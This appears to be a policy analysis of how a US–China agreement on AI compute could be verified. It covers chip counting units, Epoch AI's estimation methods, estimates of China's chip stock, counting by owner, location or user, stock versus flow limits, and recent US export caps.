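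Daley thinks better technology does not necessarily help. AI tools that detect a forbidden run more reliably can also extract more secrets from harmless-looking records, including old ones that the other side has stored. A state that fears this shares less data. Its rival then becomes less certain and asks for more, and opponents of the agreement at home use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Daley recalls the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political decisions about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

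His remedy is "filterability", which means that monitors should learn only whether the inspected state is complying, and that state should be able to verify what they collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile government. His feedback loop is also unproven, because no two states have yet tried to negotiate such an agreement. The missile treaty suggests the loop is not inevitable, since its negotiators escaped a similar deadlock by asking for less. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful and expect workable compromises for most of the AI agreements they examined.

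### Does a chip count avoid the problem?

Counting chips requires much less information than Daley's hypothetical agreement would. An inspector can count chips without knowing what they compute, who is using them or how a lab trains its models. The count need not expose weights or code, the things AI companies guard most closely.

Much of what monitoring would reveal is no longer secret. Harack and colleagues point out that a state loses nothing from monitoring if its rival's intelligence agencies already have the information. Epoch AI publishes the location and estimated size of the Horinger site and of many American ones, so declaring those sites would reveal little beyond the exact number of chips. More of this information is public in the United States, where local governments often put building and air-quality permits online. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to watch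 from outside, and found that American officials in the Cold War thought this openness put the United States at a disadvantage. China could learn much about American data centers without an agreement, so it would have to reveal more than the United States to make the exchange equal.

The trade-off remains for sites that outsiders have not found. A military that regards its chips as a source of power will not want an adversary to know where they all are, and Harack and colleagues add that knowing the locations could help someone plan a cyberattack even in peacetime. The UN board considers the conflict between transparency and security most acute where basic facts such as location or capacity could expose other strategic information. A count is therefore easiest to accept at sites outsiders already know about, where it adds the least information. Inspectors could reduce the problem by reporting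 only regional totals or by using monitoring devices that conceal their exact position, but someone would still have to confirm that the chips exist.

The total can also be a secret, as it was for the Admiralty. A country with fewer chips than its rivals believe might not want them to learn the real number. Filtering could hide the total if the agreement sets a ceiling, since the other side needs to know only whether the total is below it, but not if the agreement sets a ratio.

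Counting chips eases the trade-off but does not remove it. It may ease it enough for commercial data centers, since the count reveals little that a determined observer could not estimate. It barely eases the trade-off for military data centers.

### How much of the total outsiders have found

Observers find large sites first, but a limit on total compute also depends on counting the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that when its public database opened in November 2025, it tracked 13 large American data centers with about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15 percent of what chip makers had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the AI compute in operation. That is fast progress for a research group that relies mostly on public records and commercial images. But the estimate's 90 percent range runs from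 30 to 79 percent, so the database could still have been missing between 21 and 70 percent of the total.

Most of this gap can be explained without deliberate concealment. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it has missed many smaller than 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside. A government would find more with its own satellites and spies, though it would also be looking for sites that someone had tried to hide. The coverage figure depends on estimates of chip sales, because images of known sites cannot show how many sites are missing. Observers therefore need both images and sales estimates, and the sales estimates are the weaker evidence for chips made and used inside China.

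Observers also cannot tell from the number of chips what their owners do with them. Even in the United States, Epoch AI often cannot tell which AI company is renting a particular data center, because the contracts are secret. A government that knew the exact number of chips at Horinger would still not know whether they were being used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or do work for the army.

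## How much AI compute does each side have?

Published estimates of the American lead over China in AI compute range from about 3 to 1 to about 13 to 1. Some of that spread is measurement error, and much of the rest arises because analysts use different units and include different chips. Negotiators would have to agree on a unit and on which chips to count before a ceiling or ratio had a definite meaning.

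### Chips, H100e, TPP and watts

The simplest unit is the chip, but chips differ widely in speed, and companies do not agree on what counts as one chip. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, presented a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped. He had counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which explains Epoch AI's estimates, treats the figure as 3 million packages.

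Most analysts therefore count chips in H100e, weighting each by its peak 8-bit speed. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so 1 million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to meet US export rules for China, counts as only 0.15 H100e.

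US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), the peak number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The result is the same with 16-bit numbers, because the chip performs half as many operations and each counts twice as much. H100e and TPP therefore rank most chips alike, but they differ for a chip that has no 8-bit mode. If such a chip performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, its TPP is 8,000, about half an H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the 16-bit speed for these chips without adjusting it, so the same chip would count as a quarter of an H100e.

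A treaty could also count watts, which inspectors can estimate from outside a building. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that this powered 1.74 million H100e. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, so 100 megawatts would support about 92,000 H100e. Two years earlier, OpenAI was using 0.2 gigawatts for about 103,000 H100e, or 1.9 kilowatts each. Over those two years, its power use grew more than ninefold and its compute seventeenfold.

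Huawei's data center at Horinger still needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. An equal limit on power would therefore allow a country with the newest American chips about twice as much compute as one with Huawei's chips. The drafters would also have to specify whether the limit applied to the chips alone or to the whole site. Epoch AI's sales data count only the maximum sustained draw of the chips, and a whole site usually draws about twice that.

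### What peak speed leaves out

An H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data in and out of its memory quickly. Chips spend much of their time moving data this way during inference, when they answer users' questions. In the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference, although it counts as less than a sixth of an H100.

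Memory and the links between chips matter for the world total too. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used an index that accounts for both to measure how much agentic inference the world's chips can do. Agentic inference means running models that carry out long tasks in many steps. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while peak 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold, so the average H100e became almost 1.8 times as useful for this kind of work. Two countries could have kept to a freeze in H100e that year and still have become much better at running AI agents by replacing old chips with new ones of the same peak speed.

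Slow links between chips cause an error in the other direction. Until October 2023, Nvidia sold China the H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Zakaria counts each of the roughly 116,000 H800s that China bought as one H100e. In a large training run, where thousands of chips depend on each other's results, each H800 would probably be worth less than that.

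Software is harder to measure. Zakaria considers it an open question how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice, and few independent tests have been done. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, but only when compute is measured by the chips' rated speed.

H100e totals also include, at full weight, chips that are idle, in transit or waiting for a data center. This is mostly an advantage for a treaty, because owners can switch on idle chips.

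These errors do not all favor one country. The unit understates what China's H20s can do in inference, but probably overstates China's H800s and perhaps its Huawei Ascends.

### How Epoch AI estimates the world's stock

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates their number from financial data. For Nvidia, Epoch starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. It splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what executives tell investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. Suppose $10 billion of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2024 came from H100s. You et al. estimate that the average price that year was between $25,000 and $32,000, so Nvidia would have sold between 313,000 and 400,000 H100s that quarter.

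The revenue shares and the prices are both uncertain, so the analysts use a Monte Carlo model. A computer randomly picks a value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median estimate is the middle result, and the 90 percent interval is the range that holds the central 90 percent of results. For most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales, the top is about twice the bottom.

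Nvidia's published shipment figures allow one good check of the model's estimates. The company reported shipping 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. The model estimated 4.3 million H100-generation chips, about 8 percent too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 percent too few.

The estimates for other companies rest on less evidence. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, but Broadcom, which supplies them, earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Roughly 65 percent of that came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for 90 percent of the custom-processor revenue, or about $12 billion. Converting that revenue into a number of TPUs depends on which models Google bought, since estimated prices run from about $4,100 for one recent model to $12,000 for the next. In January 2026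 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about this mix and about Broadcom's profit margin, which raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 percent and their estimated computing capacity by 36 percent. A revision like that would matter much more under a treaty that counted H100e than under one that counted chips.

For Amazon, analysts used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two campuses held 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips. They judged from indirect evidence that this was about half of all Trainium2s. Epoch AI is less confident in its Amazon figures than in those for any other company.

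Epoch AI bases its Huawei estimate on other analysts' figures, which differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis more, partly because the official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. It estimates 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The Commerce Department's figure would equal about 160,000 H100e at most, far below that interval, so the interval depends on the choice of source as well as the uncertainty within that source.

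Epoch AI's total for all five designers is about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. This total measures computing capacity, not physical chips. The two are easy to confuse because CSIS's projections of physical chips in the United States and China at that date add up to a similar number, 18.9 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms the unit by describing a correction of 1 million H100e as around 5 percent of the total.

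The total also includes some chips that no longer work, because Epoch AI does not subtract retirements, and it leaves out chips from makers other than the five. Zakaria's figures for nine smaller Chinese chip companies, including Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, add up to about 200,000 H100e. That is 1 percent of the world total but more than a fifth of what he thinks China has made for itself.

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A summary of this work, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that growth in the compute sold each quarter slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown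 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

The total of 20 million is therefore out of date by December 2026. If the stock tripled in 2025, chip makers added about 13 million H100e that year. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million. This is a rough projection, but the stock has very likely more than doubled since the last good estimate.

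A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI found that five of the largest data center operators, or hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total. Inspectors could account for most American compute from the records of these five companies.

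### Three estimates for China

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) put China's share of the world's compute at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, less than the share of any one of the leading American hyperscalers. That figure covered only chips that Chinese companies had bought legally or that Huawei had made. Later that month, Epoch AI added smuggled chips. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total. That would give China about 2 million H100e, or 10 percent of the world's stock, so the 5 percent figure no longer represents Epoch AI's view.

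Zakaria took a supply-side approach, trying to count every chip China had obtained by any route. Unlike Epoch AI, he also included chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet.

| Source of compute | Median, H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
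| Remote access to chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most certain because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Remote access is the largest item and the least certain. Zakaria estimated it from tender documents and press reports about known projects, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. He asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him.

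In the second part of the ChinaTalk study, Nick Corvino instead estimated China's total from how much compute its AI services need. He arrived at 2.8 million H100e, close to the 2.7 million he gives as Zakaria's total. He calculated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so these uses require 431,000 H100e of installed chips. Adding 128,000 for training brought the minimum to roughly 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are active at any moment, so he divided the minimum by 0.2 to get the total.

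The two men did not compare numbers until they had finished, and the match surprised them. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino's result depends heavily on his assumption that 20 percent of chips are doing anything at a given moment. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. He also seems to correct for idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or between training runs. On average, only about 271,000 H100e would be busy (the 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training). Dividing that by 0.2 gives 1.4 million, half his published figure. The demand-side estimate is therefore compatible with China having 2.8 million H100e or much less.

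China's government has published its own figure for the country's AI compute. According to a reader's comment under Zakaria's article, an official speech put it at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop here is 1,000 trillion operations per second.) The figure is hard to interpret because the comment doesn't give the number format. If it is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, not far below the 1.8 million that Zakaria places in China. If it is for 8-bit operations, it equals half as much.

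### From 3 to 1 to more than 10 to 1

CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. China's chips consisted of 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20-type chips, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. At the conversion rates in Zakaria's article, they would be equivalent to between 1.2 and 2.5 million H100s, depending on the mix of models.

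The five American hyperscalers have 71 percent of 20 million H100e, or 14.2 million. This is a somewhat low figure for the United States because it leaves out SpaceX's xAI and the smaller American cloud companies. Compared with CSIS's figures for Chinese chips, it would put the United States ahead by between 6 and 12 to 1. Most of the increase in the ratio comes from changing the unit, since the average Chinese chip is much slower.

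With the American figure held at 14.2 million H100e, the ratio then depends on which of Zakaria's categories count as Chinese:

| What counts as Chinese compute | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips | 1.36 million H100e | 10.4 to 1 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 7.8 to 1 |
| The same, plus remote access abroad | 2.84 million | 5.0 to 1 |

The last ratio is also uncertain because China's total is uncertain. Zakaria's 90 percent range for that total is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. With the other figures unchanged, the ratio would be 8 to 1 at the low end of that range and 3 to 1 at the high end.

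Epoch AI's published shares give a similar range of ratios. Its April figures for ownership are 71 percent for the hyperscalers and just over 5 percent for Chinese companies, or about 13 to 1. By location, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, or 7 to 1. Epoch AI's older data on large GPU clusters gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent in May 2025, or 5 to 1. Customs records and a list of known clusters cover different chips, so the change from 5 to 7 does not show that China fell behind.

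If a treaty fixed the ratio of American to Chinese compute, American negotiators would want a definition that made China's stock look large, because that would raise their own allowance. They would have reason to prefer counting physical chips and including rented ones. China's negotiators would have reason to prefer counting in H100e and excluding rented chips.

### One chip, three countries

Zakaria's largest uncertainty about remote access is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that he links to the American company Oracle and to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. When an American company owns such a cluster and rents it to a Chinese one, the chips are American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. In its ownership data, Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out and does not track where the chips are. Naming a single owner can also be a simplification,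 because a technology company sometimes shares ownership of a data center with the firm that developed it or with outside investors.

Some chips would appear in neither party's total. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The users are Chinese, but neither the owner nor the host country is American or Chinese.

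Zakaria thinks the delay in sending data over long distances probably prevents China from using rented chips for large training runs. A reader of his article replied that the delay should not matter much and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, because the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with one another, inside the data center. A developer in Beijing only has to send the training data once and download the finished model.

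### The American rule on remote access

US export controls were originally based on where a chip was shipped, which left a gap for Chinese companies operating outside China. Exporters now also need a license to supply companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, a rule the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restated in its May 31 guidance (BIS, 2026). Because this rule depends on who owns the buyer, it does not cover a Malaysian or American company that buys chips legally and rents them to a Chinese customer.

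On November 16, 2026, the bureau issued a rule on remote access that requires overseas data centers serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sales of chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil face additional licensing requirements, because the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will reach unauthorized destinations. The bureau says it wants to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

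The rule could make China's remote access smaller and easier to estimate. If it ended that access entirely, the last ratio in the table above would return from 5 to 1 to nearly 8 to 1 without any chip changing owners or location. The rule would also give Washington the kind of customer records that Zakaria could not get. However, China might not see those records, and a treaty would need records that both sides could check. Because the rule covers American technology, it would also provide little information about Huawei chips in third countries.

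The United States has meanwhile allowed more direct sales to China. Under a rule that took effect in January 2026, it reviews certain exports to China case by case instead of presuming they will be denied (Baker McKenzie, *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*). The rule covers chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 and requires safeguards on who may use them remotely. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so a million of them would add compute inside China equal to more than half of Zakaria's estimate.

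Beijing has been slow to let H200s in. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of them were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland. Their combined compute is about a third of Zakaria's total for chips inside China. They count as Chinese by location only if the treaty's definition of China includes Hong Kong. They would not count at all if chips were counted by user, since nobody is using them.

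### What each way of counting would miss

| Treaty counts by | Compute it would leave out | Main practical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Chips that a country's companies rent from foreigners | Joint ownership and shell companies |
| Location | Chips that its companies own or rent abroad | Some of the chips it does count serve foreign users |
| User | Chips in storage, and others that nobody is using | Customers change often, and their contracts are secret |

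The choice could decide whether a country was in compliance. Suppose a treaty allowed the United States five times as much compute as China. For simplicity, assume that the hyperscalers own 14.2 million H100e, rent 1.03 million of these to Chinese companies in Southeast Asia, and use the rest in the United States to serve American users. China has 1.82 million at home.

The ratio is 7.8 to 1 when chips are counted by owner, and the United States is 56 percent over its limit. The ratio is 7.2 to 1 when they are counted by location, because neither total includes the rented chips. When they are counted by user, it is 4.6 to 1, and the United States is within its limit.

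Counting compute by user comes closest to measuring how much AI work each country is doing today, but it leaves out idle chips. Renters also have the weakest hold on their compute, because the owner can cut them off, or the owner's government can order the owner to do so. In a crisis, a government can most easily take over the chips on its own territory, whoever owns them, which favors counting by location. Counting by location can also draw on public data. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) uses satellite-based data that anyone can consult to report where more than 60 of the world's largest AI data centers are, three of them in China.

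Counting chips only by location would still leave a large loophole. Companies in either country could add capacity in Malaysia or the Gulf states, train models there for years and bring the models home. The drafters could close the loophole by counting the chips in each party's territory plus any that its companies own or rent elsewhere. Some chips would then count toward both parties' totals, such as those in a Malaysian data center with an American owner and a Chinese customer. Inspectors would need access to sites and customer records in countries that had not signed the agreement to check these overseas chips.

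## Should the agreement limit the stock of chips or the flow of new ones?

Once negotiators agree on whose chips count, they must choose whether to limit the chips each country has (the stock) or the chips it adds (the flow). Rivals care most about the stock, but the flow is easier to monitor, at factories and borders. As long as the world's stock grows as fast as it did in 2025, a limit on the flow will soon cover most existing chips, because new chips will outnumber old ones. After growth stops, any chips that inspectors missed at the start will matter just as much ten years later.

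### How a stock changes

If a treaty counts chips by location, a country's stock changes each year like this:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + production + imports − exports

Suppose a country starts the year with 2 million H100e, retires 0.1 million, makes 0.6 million, imports 0.5 million and exports none. It ends the year with 3 million. Smuggled chips count as imports, even though customs offices don't record them. If the treaty counts chips by owner, purchases from foreigners and sales to them replace imports and exports. Renting chips changes neither total. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out.

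Errors add up, because each year's final figure is the next year's starting figure. An inspector who misses 100,000 imported chips a year will be half a million short after five years. Inspectors therefore need to physically count the chips from time to time. If the formula gives 3 million and they find 2.8 million, someone has to explain the other 200,000.

Outsiders can estimate chip production well where it depends on the few main suppliers, but poorly inside China. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, averages two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output, 300,000 chips and 700,000 chips. Even good factory records can show the right number of chips but the wrong buyer. CNAS says Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to buy nearly 3 million chips from TSMC.

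Licenses, customs forms and company accounts record imports and exports, and two governments can compare their records of the same shipment, but smugglers avoid most of this paperwork.

Retirements are the hardest part of the count to check, because nothing changes outside the building when a chip fails or its owner scraps it. A government could report 100,000 chips as destroyed and move them to a secret site, so that its declared stock fell while its real stock stayed the same. To rule this out, inspectors would have to watch the destruction or examine the remains.

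### How long chips stay in service

The rate at which owners retire chips also determines how quickly the stock would shrink if factories stopped making new ones. Public evidence on the lifetime of AI chips is thin and mostly indirect. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks, about six years after Nvidia introduced that chip in 2020, but it does not show what share of all A100s have been scrapped. It also lists 460,904 chips of the next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. That count is higher at least partly because Nvidia sold many more of the newer chips.

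Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting a GPU for an hour had risen about 30 percent that year, which suggests that owners currently have little reason to scrap working chips. Companies may normally replace a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity. A production halt would prevent such upgrades, so chips would probably stay in service longer than they do now.

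How much of the stock remains after a halt depends as much on the age of the chips as on how long each one lasts. If a stock has tripled every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old, and another two-ninths is between one and two years old. The table shows how much of such a stock would remain after a halt under two invented assumptions about chip lifetimes.

| Years after production stops | Left if every chip lasts exactly five years | Left if 10 percent fail each year |
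|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 89% | 73% |
| 4 | 67% | 66% |
| 5 | 0% | 59% |

Real chips would not follow either column exactly, but in both, at least 73 percent of the compute remains after three years. A government that hoped to reduce its rival's stock by closing chip factories would have to wait a long time, unless the treaty also required the parties to destroy chips.

### What fast growth changes

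The world's stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, it would grow by 73 percent during six months of negotiations, so the starting date of a freeze matters a great deal. The newest chips also come to dominate quickly. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), by January 2026 Nvidia was earning most of its AI revenue from the newer B300 and less than 10 percent from the H100.

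Negotiators would also have to decide what to do about chips that companies had bought but not yet installed. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, only about 12 to 16 million were running. A freeze on that date at the number sold would have let companies switch on the rest, raising the compute in use by 25 to 67 percent. A freeze at the number running would have kept 4 to 8 million H100e switched off. This gap may be narrowing. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and a matter of weeks by the end of that year.

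Fast growth has one benefit for inspectors, which is that it makes old cheating less important. Suppose that 1 million of the world's 20 million H100e are hidden when an agreement begins, and that nobody hides any more afterward:

| | World stock | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 million H100e | 5% |
| After the stock triples once | 60 million | 1.7% |
| After it triples twice | 180 million | 0.6% |
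| After any number of years under a freeze | 20 million | 5% |

A freeze therefore preserves the value of past cheating. Even if the cap allowed 20 percent growth a year, the hidden share would take 12 years to fall to 0.6 percent.

The effect is larger when the hidden chips belong to the weaker party. Suppose state A has 10 million H100e, and state B declares 2 million but hides another 1 million. The declared ratio is 5 to 1, and the real one is 3.3 to 1. If both declared stocks triple twice, A has 90 million and B has 19 million, including the hidden chips, so the real ratio rises to 4.7 to 1. Under a freeze, it stays at 3.3 to 1. So B has a strong reason to hide chips before a freeze, and A has a strong reason to insist on a careful first count.

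Growth in the total stock of chips reduces a cheater's hidden share only if the cheater stops hiding more. To keep that share at 5 percent, the cheater would have to hide another 2 million H100e in the first year and 6 million in the second. Inspectors who watched factories and shipments would have a chance of noticing those chips being made or moved.

A freeze could also slowly reduce the share of chips that are already hidden, if the parties were allowed to replace declared chips that failed. If 10 percent of chips failed each year, the 1 million hidden H100e would shrink to 590,000 after five years, and the hidden share would fall from 5 percent to about 3 percent, unless their owner could secretly replace them too.

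### Ceilings, production caps and trade caps

The three main ways to limit hardware leave different gaps:

| Limit | Chips hoarded before the agreement | Chips from domestic factories | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the stock | Covered, if inspectors find them | Covered, if inspectors find them | Covered only if the treaty counts renters |
| Cap on production | Not covered | Covered, except at secret factories | Not covered |
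| Cap on trade | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the host country also has a cap |

A production cap slows the growth of the stock but does not immediately stop it. If the world kept making chips at the 2025 rate, about 13 million H100e a year, the stock would grow from 20 million to 60 million in three years. If the stock instead kept tripling every year, it would reach 540 million. Under the cap, the stock would stop growing once retirements matched production, at about 67 million H100e if chips lasted five years and 133 million if they lasted ten. Negotiators would therefore need to know how long chips last to know what total a production cap allows.

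The United States and China could not impose a cap on chip production alone, since TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan. A production cap also doesn't determine who gets the chips. The richer country could buy most of each year's output and widen its lead even if every factory complied.

A trade cap can only restrain a country that depends on imports. It also encourages that country to build its own factories, whose output is harder for outsiders to observe.

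A stock ceiling covers the most, but inspectors would still need to monitor flows. If the world froze its stock at 20 million H100e and chips lasted five years, factories would have to make an average of 4 million H100e a year as replacements. Inspectors would have to check that each new chip replaced one that was really gone.

### The diffusion framework's country caps

The closest thing to a national compute ceiling so far was an American export rule from the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) capped many countries' purchases of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies faced no cap, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Malaysia, could each import 790 million TPP between 2025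 and 2027. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts this to 49,901 H100e. A country that used up its allowance in 2025 could import no more under the cap until after 2027.

The rule capped cumulative imports, although the bureau called the figure a "cumulative maximum installed base allocation", which sounds like a limit on the stock. Officials would have counted only exports from the start of the rule, so chips already in a country did not use up its allowance. The rule started the count on its effective date, January 13, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave January 1. Officials would have subtracted chips that had been lost, damaged, relocated or resold, or had failed. That makes sense for an importer replacing broken chips, but it would be risky in a treaty because a chip that someone has moved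 or resold still works.

Large amounts of compute were also exempt from the country caps:

- **Small orders.** Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100e, outside the cap. Ten companies that did this for three years would together bring in about 51,000 H100e, more than the country's whole allowance.
- **Approved local companies.** A company that met strict security conditions got its own allowance in each country, rising from about 40,000 H100e in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. Several such companies could operate in one country. The bureau set the amounts to keep them about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.
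- **Approved American companies.** They had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the allied group. A company with 2 million H100e could therefore put 140,000 in Malaysia, almost three times Malaysia's own cap.

The US government could also double a country's cap in return for promises to protect the chips. The 790 million TPP cap therefore limited what buyers without special approval could import, apart from small orders, and not the total compute a country could host.

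The rule could still have restricted renting by Chinese companies. CSIS expected it to affect Malaysia most, and cited a projection that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity there by 2027. If half of that power ran AI chips as efficient as OpenAI's at the end of 2025, it would support about 280,000 H100e, more than five times the country cap. A cap on the host country limits such projects even if the treaty doesn't count rented chips as Chinese compute, although an approved company could still have built some of them.

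CSIS also argues that the caps would shrink as chips improved, because 50,000 H100s have the same TPP as about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 GB300s, two newer Nvidia products. This is misleading about compute, since the smaller number of chips could do the same number of operations. The country's share of the world's compute would shrink, though, as the world's stock grew. If that stock tripled twice, a fixed allowance would fall to a ninth of its original share.

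The caps were never tested because the Trump administration said on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised a formal repeal and a replacement in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). A copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on August 26, 2026, still included instructions for calculating TPP for countries with an allocation, a remnant of the caps. The episode shows that a government can define a national limit in a single unit and plan to publish a running total of licenses, but not whether anyone could have checked how many chips were actually in each country.

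### The cap on H200 sales to China

The second American limit, set in January 2026 by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), tied China's imports of H200s and similar chips to American purchases. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau could not exceed 50 percent of the TPP that American customers had bought for use in the United States since the product's launch. An independent American laboratory also had to test samples from each shipment in the United States, which gave officials a place to check the chips before export.

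CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, 1.7 million of them to American customers. Half of that 1.7 million is 850,000, and AMD's comparable chip brings the total to nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. If Washington approved every chip eligible under the rule, the total could reach 2.3 million.

The cap is a ratio of sales since launch, not of the two countries' stocks. Officials never subtract retired chips, so the allowance would stay the same even if American companies scrapped all their H200s. It grows only when Americans buy more of the same product, and most of them had already moved on to newer chips, so the allowance was close to fixed. The 900,000 H200 equivalents would equal about 6 percent of the compute that the five big American data center companies owned at the end of 2025. If that compute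 tripled, the share would fall to 2 percent. CNAS agrees that America's lead would widen if exports stayed fixed, but still considers the sales harmful because the chips would be enough to train models as good as the best American ones.

CNAS also doubts that the rule could control who uses the chips once they are in China. The rule required exporters to list remote customers from China and several other countries, relying on information from the buyers. CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect a company like Alibaba to report its customers against the Communist Party's wishes.

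The cap seems to have mattered less in practice than Beijing's own restrictions. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported negligible deliveries as late as July. The first chips arrived in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each buyer's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing was still withholding approval for large-scale imports in early November, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

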